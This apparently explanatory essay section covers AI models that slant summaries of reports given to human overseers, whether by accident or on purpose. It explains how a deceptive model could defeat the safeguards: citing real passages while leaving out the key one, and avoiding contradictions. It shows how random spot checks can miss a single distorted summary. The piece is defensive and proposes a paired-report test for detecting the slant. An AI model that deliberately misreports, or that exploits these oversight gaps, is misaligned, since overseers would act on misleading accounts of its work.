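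### Honest error and deliberate slanting

The comparison between 20 reports and 200 summaries no longer holds if a model misrepresents the very reports that would stop a project. A summary can mislead by mistake or because the system that wrote it is biased toward one outcome. Parking Summary A could have misled for either reason, since a careless writer and one who wanted to abolish parking minimums might choose the same five true sentences.

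A model can write slanted summaries without intending to mislead. Saunders and colleagues warn that if people don't check a model's work carefully, training on their approval may teach it to produce work that looks good but has systematic flaws. Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries pushed decisions in a favorable direction and others in an unfavorable one, with no sign of intent. None of these studies tested a model that was trying to mislead its overseer. The closest evidence comes from the misleading summaries that Saunders and colleagues asked people to write.

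Deliberate slanting weakens most of the remedies. A model can link every sentence to a real passage and still leave out the passage that matters. A second copy of the same model may slant the summary in the same way, so the independent summary should come from another developer's model. Some participants in Recchia and colleagues' study identified wrong answers by noticing that the model had contradicted itself, but a model that is good at deception would avoid such contradictions.

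Checking a random sample of summaries against their sources remains useful if the overseer chooses the sample after the model has finished. But if the model distorts only the one summary that matters out of 200, a check of 20 has a 90 percent chance of missing it. Overseers should therefore always read the source behind a high-stakes decision, however reliable earlier summaries have been.

The pattern of errors can hint at their cause. If each error were equally likely to favor or oppose approval, the chance of ten in a row favoring it would be about 1 in 1,000. Such a run would show that the errors were biased toward approval, but not that the bias was deliberate.

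A more informative test is to have a model summarize two versions of the same report, one in which its own system passed a safety test and one in which it failed, with equally important conditions attached to each result. The evaluator repeats this with many reports and counts how often the summaries omit the conclusion or a condition. If they omit bad news more often than good news, the company should stop using that model to report on its own work, even if no one can show that the slant is deliberate.
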